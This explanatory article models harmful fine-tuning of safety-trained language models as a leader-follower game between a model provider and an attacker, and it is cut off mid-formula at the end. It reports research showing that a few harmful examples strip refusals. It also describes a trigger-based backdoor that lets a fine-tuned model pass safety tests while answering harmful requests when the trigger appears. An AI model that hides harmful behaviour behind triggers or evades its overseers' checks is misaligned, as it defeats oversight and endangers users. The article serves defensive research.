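# Harmful fine-tuning as a leader-follower game between provider and attacker

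## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what can each side do?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests, whether on purpose or by accident. The provider is the organisation that trains the model and publishes it or sells customised versions of it. The attacker is whoever fine-tunes the model to get harmful help from it. The provider must settle much of its defence before the attacker acts, and the attacker can often study that defence before responding, so the contest can be modelled as a game with a fixed order of moves. What each side can do depends on how the provider gives access to the model and on some facts about training.

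### Fine-tuning and safety training

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the desired answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that solves

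$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, m for the number of examples, s for the model's standing instructions, u for the user's message and a for the target answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the answers in the dataset as probable as possible, whether those answers are good or bad.

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. This gives training the most freedom, but it takes a lot of memory, and each customised copy is as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. *LoRA* (2021) reports that on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method trains up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and needs a third of the graphics-processor memory, with results about as good.

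Safety training is mostly more fine-tuning. The provider trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the updates. A little goes a long way. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training set, made a LLaMA model substantially safer without much loss on standard benchmarks. (With too many, the model began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process.)

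A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and a small number can also remove those refusals. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. As the share of harmful training data rose, the model's error on its original safety examples also rose, which means it was losing its refusals. Its error on harmful answers fell as training went on, even for harmful questions outside the training set, so the model had learned a general tendency to comply.

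Research on the model's internals supports the same conclusion. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, cites evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. If so, the model still has the harmful knowledge it gained in pre-training, behind a fairly thin layer of refusals.

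### Ten examples in 2023, and the picture now

Several groups reported in October 2023 that fine-tuning could remove safety training. In the best-known demonstration, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5, the worst grade.

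| Model | Before | 10 harmful examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 and took five weight updates on Llama. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so memorised answers cannot explain the result.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the models' safety, though less than harmful data did. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama from 0.3% to 16.1%.

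The finding about deliberate attacks still held when Li and colleagues ran their own tests on newer open models with one to four billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, two safety-trained models answered 94% and 96% of harmful requests. Ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, used adversarially, cut the refusal rate of one model from 74% to 6% and of the other from 100% to 22%. These models are small, and for large commercial ones the survey relies on other people's experiments, including one in which fine-tuning brought models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic close to the maximum harmfulness score.

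The finding about accidents now looks less general. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on 5,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, one refused more harmful requests (95%, up from 82%) and the other barely changed. These results are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because Li and colleagues used LoRA and counted refusal phrases, while Qi and colleagues updated all of Llama's weights and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Still, ordinary customisation does not seem to damage every model, and the amount of damage probably depends on the model and the training settings.

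### Fine-tuning services and open weights

In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the finished model but not its weights. Apart from the data, an attacker controls very little. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the only adjustable setting was the number of passes through the dataset. Even so, Stanford HAI (2024) argued that such a service brings the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one.

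With open weights, the provider can't control what people do with their copies after release. An attacker chooses the data, the training method and every setting, can start again after each failure, and doesn't have to tell anyone. The provider can, however, try the attack itself before release. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company fine-tuned its own open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

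OpenAI notified developers on May 7, 2026 that the availability of its self-serve fine-tuning would change. According to a customer who quoted the notice in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI is winding down the service. Active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, and models they have already customised will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. Other companies sell the same kind of service, and *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) names Mistral as an example.

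### Attackers and careless customers

Some customers upload harmful data without meaning harm. Huang and colleagues describe customers who collect training data for their business and do not, or cannot, filter out the harmful part. They consider this the more common case. Deliberate uploads worry providers more. Huang and colleagues suggest a slightly odd motive for these, which is to frame the provider, whose own servers would then send out the harmful answers. The attacker in the rest of this account simply wants the help that the original model refuses to give.

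The distinction between a careless customer and an attacker matters for defence because only the attacker adapts to the provider's protections. A provider worried about accidents can tune its protections to typical data and settings. Good average performance is not enough against an attacker, who will look for the data and settings that the protections handle worst.

### What the attacker can vary

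Most studies of the service setting assume that the attacker hides harmful examples among ordinary ones, so that a share p of the uploaded data is harmful and 1 − p is ordinary. The number of harmful examples matters separately from the share, and a limit on the share alone would miss its effect. When Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the dataset while holding the harmful share at 20%, the fine-tuned model became both better at its task and more harmful.

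The effect of training length depends on the data. Qi and colleagues found that the number of passes over the data made little difference with 100 openly harmful examples. When they used ten examples with no openly harmful content, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate reached 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. A provider that tested only the three-pass version would have thought the data fairly safe.

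The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In the experiments with Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally damaged safety more.

The fine-tuning data may be openly harmful, disguised, or apparently harmless. Disguised data is hard to catch. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of those ten examples.

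The attack budget consists of the training examples, training steps, computing power and repeated attempts available to the attacker. With open weights, only the attacker's own resources limit this budget, but a fine-tuning service can cap part of it.

### Where the provider can act

The provider can act before, during or after fine-tuning, and most of the literature sorts defences this way. As *Surgery* (2026) defines them, alignment-stage defences make the model more robust during safety training, before any user has access to it. Fine-tuning-stage defences keep the model close to its safe starting point or filter harmful data out of the upload. Post-fine-tuning defences try to restore a model that harmful training has damaged.

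A provider that defends its model before fine-tuning does the work once, not for every customer. However, it has little information about the attack. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that the provider sees none of the user's data and does not know what share of it is harmful. The provider may have its own harmful examples for developing the defence, but Huang and colleagues insist that these must differ from the attacker's for the test to be valid. The defence also stays fixed during fine-tuning, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may fail under many training steps or a high learning rate.

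During fine-tuning, the provider can mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to 100 harmful ones, which cut GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. The provider can also filter the data, but filters make mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones. At that miss rate, an upload with 130 harmful examples would keep about ten of them, which was enough to undo a model's safety training in 2023.

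After fine-tuning, the provider can test the finished model and repair it or decline to serve it. An attacker can also prepare for this test, by training the model to give harmful answers mainly when a request contains a hidden trigger phrase. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 with a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% on plain requests, which an ordinary safety check would probably have passed, but the rate rose to 63.3% when the requests contained the trigger.

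When a model's weights are open, the provider can defend it only before release. The attacker then runs the fine-tuning and has no reason to add safety examples or repair the model afterward.

### Measuring harm and capability

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers with harmful content. One way to estimate it, which takes little compute, is to search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and count every answer without them as a success. Li and colleagues do this in their refusal tests, where the attack success rate is one minus the refusal rate. However, an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless or harmless. Other researchers have a second model judge whether each answer is harmful.

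The choice of measure can change which defence looks best. When Akram and colleagues compared defences on Llama-2-7B, the one with the least harmful content by OpenAI's moderation score did not keep the most refusals. They used ten prompts and ran each defence once, so this is only tentative evidence.

An attack success rate also means little without the rate from before the attack. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a small Llama model reached about 95% after the attack, but it had refused at most 2% of those requests beforehand.

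Graded harmfulness scores, such as the 1-to-5 scale that Qi and colleagues used, also record how bad an answer is. Studies report the average grade, the share of answers with the worst grade, or both. The names of these measures can mislead anyone comparing papers. In many studies, the "harmful score", as Huang and colleagues call it, is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags, so it is closer to an attack success rate than to a grade.

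Capability tests check whether the model is still useful. Some measure accuracy on the customer's own task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or solving school mathematics problems. Others, such as the MMLU benchmark, measure general knowledge. A provider needs these results because it can't sell customisation if its defence ruins it. But these tests don't measure safety. Huang and colleagues found that task accuracy hardly changed as the share of harmful data rose, so a provider that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

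The attacker also wants the model to stay capable. A model that complies with every request but can no longer answer competently is of little use, and heavy training can cause this. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the Alpaca dataset did not always raise the harmfulness rate, and they suspect that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests too. The capability floor is the least general ability the attacked model must keep to be useful to the attacker. An attack that leaves the model below this floor has failed, even if the model no longer refuses.

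## What is a leader-follower game, and why does it matter who moves first?

A provider that expects attackers to study its defence has to choose that defence with their response in mind. Game theorists model such situations as leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader acts first, and the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. In the standard example, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a firm able to commit to its output before the other decides can do significantly better than if both chose at the same time.

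### Best responses and equilibria

In a game, each combination of the players' actions gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A player can choose a single action, which is a pure strategy, or choose at random with a set probability for each action, which is a mixed strategy. With mixed strategies, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by those probabilities.

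A commitment is a choice that the leader makes first and cannot change before the follower responds. The follower's best response is the action that gives the follower the highest payoff, given the leader's commitment. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the commitment that is best for the leader, given that the follower will best respond, and the follower plays that best response.

When both players choose at once, neither can react to the other's choice. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Each player takes the other's strategy as given, whereas a Stackelberg leader chooses a strategy partly because of how the follower will respond to it.

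### A game with two actions each

The game below is Conitzer's example with one point added to each of the leader's payoffs, which changes nobody's choices. The leader picks the row and the follower picks the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader should play Up, which gives the leader 2 instead of 1 against Left and 4 instead of 3 against Right. The follower can work this out and will play Left, the better reply to Up. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

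If the leader commits to Down, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3. Down is the leader's worse action whatever the follower plays, but committing to it still benefits the leader because it changes the follower's choice.

A mere promise to play Down would not work. Once the follower had chosen Right, the leader would rather play Up and collect 4, and a follower who foresaw this would choose Left. Conitzer therefore requires that the commitment be absolute and that the follower see it before moving. (AI providers may fall short on both counts, since a fine-tuning service can change its filters and need not disclose them.)

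The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it plays Down with probability p and Up otherwise. The follower then expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Right is a best response whenever p is at least one half. The leader expects 2 − p if the follower plays Left and 4 − p if the follower plays Right. It therefore wants the smallest p for which the follower still plays Right.

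| Probability of Down | Follower's best response | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 2 |
| 0.4 | Left | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | Left or Right | 1.5 or 3.5 |
| 0.51 | Right | 3.49 |
| 0.6 | Right | 3.4 |
| 1 | Right | 3 |

The even mixture gives the leader 3.5, provided that the follower, who is indifferent at that point, chooses Right.

For this to work, the follower must know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a coin in public and then committed to whichever action came up, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right. The leader would get 2 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by committing to Down.

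The right mixture also depends on the follower's payoffs. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) uses almost the same game, but the follower gets 2 instead of 1 when the players choose Down and Right. The follower is then indifferent when the leader plays Down only a third of the time, and the leader's best commitment is worth about 3.67. A leader who misjudged this payoff would mix in the wrong proportions. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) points out that the leader has to know the follower's payoffs, while the follower only has to see the commitment.

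### When the follower is indifferent

The table shows how much can depend on a tie. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower resolves ties against the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, write the leader's payoff under each assumption as

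$$H=\max_{x}\ \max_{y\in BR(x)} u_L(x,y) \qquad\qquad L=\sup_{x}\ \min_{y\in BR(x)} u_L(x,y)$$

where x is the leader's mixed strategy, BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to it, and u with subscript L is the leader's payoff. The second formula has a supremum, a value that the leader can approach but may never reach. In the worked game both values are 3.5. Against an unhelpful follower, though, there is no best commitment, because a leader who plays Down with probability 0.51 could always do slightly better with 0.501.

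The two values agree in almost every game, a result that Bulinski and colleagues credit to *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010). This result is the main justification for the optimistic assumption. The values can differ when, for example, two actions give the follower exactly the same payoff whatever the leader does, because no small adjustment by the leader can then make the follower prefer one of them.

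The recommended strategy can be unsafe even when the values are equal. Bulinski and colleagues call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one there is a single best commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. This is because the leader's payoff changes linearly with the probabilities as long as the follower's reply stays the same, so the best point lies at an edge of the range, which is either a pure strategy or a point where another reply becomes equally good for the follower.

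A leader can reduce the risk from a follower's mistake by staying away from the tie. At 0.51, a follower who carelessly plays Left loses only 0.02, but the leader's payoff falls from 3.49 to 1.49. At 0.6, the follower would lose 0.2 by making the same mistake, so it is less likely, and the leader's payoff without the mistake is only 0.1 below the ideal 3.5. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that build in such a margin by assuming the follower may choose any nearly best response, including the one that hurts the leader most.

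### What commitment is worth, and how to compute it

Committing to a pure strategy can be a bad idea. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose if the opponent sees the commitment. Committing to play each action with probability one third does no harm.

Von Stengel and Zamir prove that with mixed strategies, leading is never a disadvantage, in the sense that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash payoffs. The leader can always commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's Nash strategy is still a best response. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader therefore gets at least its Nash payoff. Without that assumption, the leader's payoff may fall anywhere in an interval, but that interval, taken as a whole, is still at least as high as the one for Nash equilibria.

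The result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Conitzer explains this through linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The leader's best correlated equilibrium maximises its payoff under the constraint that neither player gains by disobeying. A leader who can commit needs no incentive to obey, so its own constraints drop out, and removing constraints can't lower a maximum.

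Linear programming also gives a practical way to find the best commitment, which Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006. For each follower action j, one asks for the best mixed strategy x that makes j a best response:

$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\,u_L(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,j) \ \ge\ \sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,k)\ \text{ for every action } k$$

The x's must be probabilities that add up to one. The program for a follower action has no solution if no commitment makes that action a best response. The leader picks the best of the remaining solutions. In the worked game, the program for Left gives the leader 2, from always playing Up, and the program for Right gives 3.5, from the even mixture.

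The time needed to compute the leader's best strategy grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table, which computer scientists consider tractable. When Conitzer wrote, nobody knew a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, and complexity results gave reason to doubt that one exists. So a leader's problem can be easier than that of a player who moves at the same time as the opponent. This advantage disappears when the leader faces several possible types of follower and knows only how likely each one is. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the problem is then NP-hard, so no algorithm will solve every large case quickly unless a widely held conjecture is false.

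### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, for such games,

$$\max_{x}\min_{j} u_L(x,j) \;=\; \min_{y}\max_{i} u_L(i,y)$$

The left side is what the leader can guarantee by committing to a mixed strategy x, after which the follower picks the most damaging action j. On the right side, the follower commits to y first and the leader responds. The two sides are equal, so moving first neither helps nor hurts, and the best strategies to commit to are also the Nash equilibrium strategies. It also doesn't matter how the follower breaks ties, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

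The theorem applies only if players can use mixed strategies and the first mover's random draw stays hidden until the other player has acted. Otherwise, moving first can be a disadvantage even in a zero-sum game, as it is for a player who shows rock first in rock-paper-scissors. The contest over harmful fine-tuning is probably not zero-sum, since the provider also cares about how well the model serves honest customers, which may not matter to the attacker.

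### Security games

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, introduced a class of games for guards who cannot be everywhere. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender spreads limited inspection over several targets, and an attacker then picks one. The coverage of a target is the probability that a guard protects it. Each target t has four payoffs: one for the defender and one for the attacker if the attack meets a guard, and one for each if it does not. With coverage c, an attack on t gives the defender and the attacker on average

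$$U_d = c\,U_d^{\text{cov}}(t) + (1-c)\,U_d^{\text{unc}}(t) \qquad\qquad U_a = c\,U_a^{\text{cov}}(t) + (1-c)\,U_a^{\text{unc}}(t)$$

Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game still need not be zero-sum, because the attacker may care about things that hardly affect the defender, such as the cost of mounting the attack or its propaganda value.

Large games stay manageable because payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there. Five checkpoints can be placed on twenty roads in 15,504 ways, but the defender only has to choose twenty coverage probabilities, the chance that each road has a checkpoint. In the simplest games, the best coverage lowers the attacker's expected payoff to the same level on every target worth attacking.

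A defender often does not know whether the attacker has been watching. If so, the Stackelberg model applies, and if not, a game with simultaneous moves is a better description. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when the defender can ignore this question. They proved that it can whenever a guard who is able to protect a set of targets can also protect any part of that set. Every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is then also a Nash strategy. The condition holds for airport checkpoints, where each guard protects one place. It does not hold naturally for air marshals, who must fly complete tours. (A marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and attackers would have to believe it.)

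One of their examples shows what can go wrong without the condition. A single patrol can protect targets 1 and 2 together, or else two other targets that hardly interest the attacker. The payoffs for the first pair are:

| | Target 1, covered | Target 1, uncovered | Target 2, covered | Target 2, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The defender much prefers an attack on target 1. If it commits to protecting the pair half the time, the attacker expects 3.5 from either target. Assuming the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor, it attacks target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. If the defender protected the pair more often, the attacker would choose target 2. But if both sides move at once, the defender can't influence the attacker by protecting the pair less often, so it always protects the pair. The attacker then chooses target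 2, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases seem to be rare when the attacker strikes only one target. In experiments on games that did not meet the condition, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg strategy was still a Nash strategy in the great majority of games. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once, even when each guard protected only one place.

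### Airports, flights and harbours

Several American security agencies have used these games to plan their work. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for AI oversight and reports that it has saved the US government more than $100 million. This is partly the developers' own assessment, because co-author Milind Tambe helped to build the systems for Los Angeles airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard. The savings also do not measure how many attacks the schedules deterred.

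At Los Angeles International Airport, the police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and anyone who observed a fixed schedule could plan around it. Pita and colleagues built a program called ARMOR that treats the police as the leader and allows for several types of attacker. Each type sees the checkpoint policy and then picks a road or decides not to attack. The police began using ARMOR for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November. Officers could override its schedules, and it alerted them when their changes made the patrols too predictable.

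*IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) applied the same idea to the Federal Air Marshal Service, which cannot put marshals on every flight. The service began limited use of the program in October 2009.

The US Coast Guard schedules harbour patrols with PROTECT, which Shieh, An and colleagues developed with Coast Guard staff and describe in *PROTECT*. It started in Boston in April 2011 and in New York in early 2012, then spread to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. The Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success. Earlier systems assumed that the attacker always finds the best response. *PROTECT* instead uses a quantal response model, in which attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The defender therefore no longer has to count on an attacker who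 is indifferent between targets choosing the one that is best for the defender.

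## How is harmful fine-tuning written down as such a game?

Describing a contest as a game means specifying the players, the order in which they move, what each knows when moving, and what each wants. Research on harmful fine-tuning usually specifies only some of these. Many papers set out a two-level problem, in which the provider chooses a model while predicting how the attacker's training will change it, but never mention Stackelberg. Few papers write out both players' payoffs, and the clearest example of one that does concerns an attack that involves no training.

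### Choices and knowledge

With open weights, the provider's move is the set of weights θ that it publishes. Until then, it can train the model as it likes and choose the data and settings for its simulated attack, the harmful training run that it carries out itself to prepare for real ones. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this control ends at release. From then on, the provider does not know which data or training method the attacker will use, and either may differ from what it simulated. The attacker has the weights, chooses the data and the whole training strategy, and may also alter the weights before training.

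Papers define the attacker's success differently. For Li, Wang and colleagues, the attacker succeeds if training makes the defended model about as good at the harmful task as the same training would make an undefended one. By that standard, a defence can fail even if neither model becomes very dangerous. Other papers count only how many harmful requests the attacked model answers.

The attacker may also know how the defence works. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) assume this in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, following Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows its design. They also assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defence was added. An attacker with such a copy would use it instead, so a provider gains little by adding protection to a model it has already published.

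### The two-level problem

Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, give a compact version of the provider's problem. The attacker starts from the weights θ and fine-tunes them in the ordinary way on a harmful dataset, D with subscript "attack". They write the weights that result as A(θ, D). The provider then looks for

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{ASR}\big(A(\theta,D_{\text{attack}}),\,D_{\text{test}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{util}},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[U(x,y)\big]\ \ge\ u$$

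ASR is the attack success rate, measured on harmful requests that the attacker did not train on. In the constraint, x is an ordinary request, y is the model's answer, U measures the answer's accuracy, and u is the lowest average accuracy that the provider will accept. From the models that meet this minimum, the provider picks the one that answers the fewest harmful requests after the attacker has trained it.

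This is bilevel optimisation, an optimisation problem with a second one inside it, because A(θ, D) is itself the result of a minimisation. The provider has to judge a candidate model by what harmful training would turn it into, not by how it behaves now.

In game terms, θ is the provider's commitment and A(θ, D) is the attacker's reply. Wen and colleagues do not call this a Stackelberg game, and their attacker is a limited follower who applies one training recipe to one dataset whatever the provider has done. To give a true best response, the attacker would also have to choose the data, training length and settings that work best against this particular θ. The provider can't solve even the limited problem as written, because it does not know the attacker's dataset. It has to use its own harmful data instead and approximate a solution by training against simulated attacks.

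Many defences simplify the problem further and treat the attack as any change δ to the weights within some permitted set S:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta+\delta,\,x,\,y)\big]$$

L is the loss the provider wants to keep low. In this version the attacker only wants to raise it, so the game is zero-sum. This version leaves out capability and cost, except through the limits that the set S places on the attacker.

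A provider that publishes weights can't hide a random choice of model, since the attacker sees which one it released. It therefore commits to a pure strategy, so moving first can be a disadvantage even though the game is zero-sum. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, compared orders of play in a related game, in which an adversary makes tiny changes to an image or other input so that a classifier gets it wrong. The classifier's loss at equilibrium was higher when it led than when the adversary led or both moved at once.

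They still recommend the model with the classifier as leader. One reason is that, for networks of a fixed size, a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies need not exist, while they proved that a Stackelberg equilibrium does. This order of play is also more realistic, since people usually attack a classifier that someone has already trained, as they do with open-weight language models.

### The attacker's payoff and the capability floor

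Muhamed and colleagues write out a Stackelberg game with separate payoffs. They study an attack that finds the internal signal a model uses for refusing and removes it without any training, and they explicitly exclude fine-tuning. But their formulas don't depend on how the attack changes the model, so the attack a can also be a fine-tuning run, although their experimental results carry over less easily.

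The attacker's payoff is

$$u_A(\theta,a)=\mathrm{ASR}(\theta,a)\;-\;\lambda\,\big[\tau-U(\theta,a)\big]_+\;-\;c(a)$$

The attacker gains from harmful compliance and loses from a shortfall in capability and the cost of the attack. U is now the general ability of the attacked model, and τ is the capability floor. The brackets with a plus sign mean that the term counts only when it is positive, so ability above the floor brings neither penalty nor reward. λ is the penalty for each point below the floor. The last term, c(a), is the cost of the attack, which for fine-tuning would include examples, computing power and, in a fine-tuning service, the provider's fees.

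Suppose an attack reaches a success rate of 70%, leaves the model 10 points below the floor and costs the equivalent of 5 points. With λ = 2 the payoff is 70 − 20 − 5 = 45. With λ = 6 it falls to 70 − 60 − 5 = 5. The attacker would then do better with a milder attack that reached 30% at the same cost and did no damage, for a payoff of 30 − 5 = 25.

The attacker can also use the formula to decide when to stop. Muhamed and colleagues point out that in an attack that proceeds in rounds, another round is worthwhile only if the gain in compliance exceeds the added penalty and cost. For fine-tuning, a round would be some further training. But an attacker who looks only one round ahead can stop too early. In the ten-example experiment by Qi and colleagues, most of the harm appeared only after the third pass over the data.

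The provider's problem is

$$\theta^{*}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a\in BR(\theta)}\Big[\mathrm{ASR}(\theta,a)+\mu\,\big[\tau_D-U(\theta,\varnothing)\big]_+ + C_D(\theta)\Big]$$

BR(θ) is the set of the attacker's best responses to θ, and ∅ means that nobody has attacked the model. Three things count against the provider: harmful compliance after the attack, an unattacked model that falls below the provider's own standard of usefulness, and the cost of the defence. The numbers μ and τ with subscript D play the same part for the provider as λ and τ do for the attacker.

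The maximum in this formula breaks ties. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the provider assumes it will face the most harmful one. This is the weak Stackelberg assumption, and it seems right here because an attacker has no reason to spare the provider. The game is not zero-sum with these payoffs, partly because the attacker's expenses do not in themselves benefit the provider.

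From these payoffs Muhamed and colleagues derive a simpler measure, the capability-constrained attack success rate:

$$\text{CC-ASR}_{\tau}(\theta)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}\,:\;U(\theta,a)\,\ge\,\tau}\ \mathrm{ASR}(\theta,a)$$

This is the highest success rate that any attack in the family 𝒜 achieves while keeping the model at or above the floor. They call a defence deterrent at level q if this rate is below q. This definition replaces the gradual penalty with a strict rule and has no cost term, so the attack budget has to be reflected in which attacks 𝒜 includes.

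*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same rule to fine-tuning. For each model and type of attack, it tests 40 combinations of settings and discards those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. It then reports the most harmful of the rest. The minimum score here depends on the model's original score, whereas τ is a fixed level.

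The attacker's best result depends heavily on where the capability floor is set. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% drop in capability, harmfulness scores rose further, with especially large jumps for two small Qwen models. With no limit, the search produced models that complied readily but might have been too damaged to give much practical help. The provider has to guess how much capability the attacker needs, which probably varies. Someone who wants crude scam messages can use a weaker model than someone who wants help with difficult chemistry. Hossain and colleagues say that an attack may not always need to preserve capability to succeed.

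### Two moves or three

The game has a different length depending on how the provider gives access to the model.

| Move | Open weights | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider publishes the protected weights | The provider chooses the base model, the filters and the settings on offer |
| 2 | The attacker chooses data and settings and trains the model | The attacker uploads data and picks from the settings on offer |
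| 3 | None | The provider screens the data, runs the training, tests the result and decides whether to serve it |

Once the provider publishes the weights, it has no further move, so the two-level problem describes the whole game. For a fine-tuning service, the two-level problem leaves out the step in the last row, and how to add it depends on when the provider decides what to do at that step.

If the provider has fixed its rules in advance and attackers can find out what they are, the third move only carries out a policy. The provider is then the leader throughout, and it commits to both the model and the policy. If the provider instead decides case by case, it is responding to the upload, so the attacker leads in that part of the game. The attacker would then reason backwards from what the provider will find worth doing once the data has arrived. For example, a threat to examine every upload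 by hand would not be credible if the examination cost more than the provider expected to lose by skipping it.

The third move also lets a service commit to a mixed strategy, which is impossible with open weights. The service can inspect uploads at random and keep each choice secret until the attacker has acted.

### Data poisoning, where the attacker leads

Research on data poisoning uses the same mathematics with the roles reversed. In data poisoning, an attacker slips bad examples into data that somebody else will train on. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write it as

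$$\max_{D_p}\ L(D_v,\,w_*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_*\in\arg\min_{w}\ L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\;w)$$

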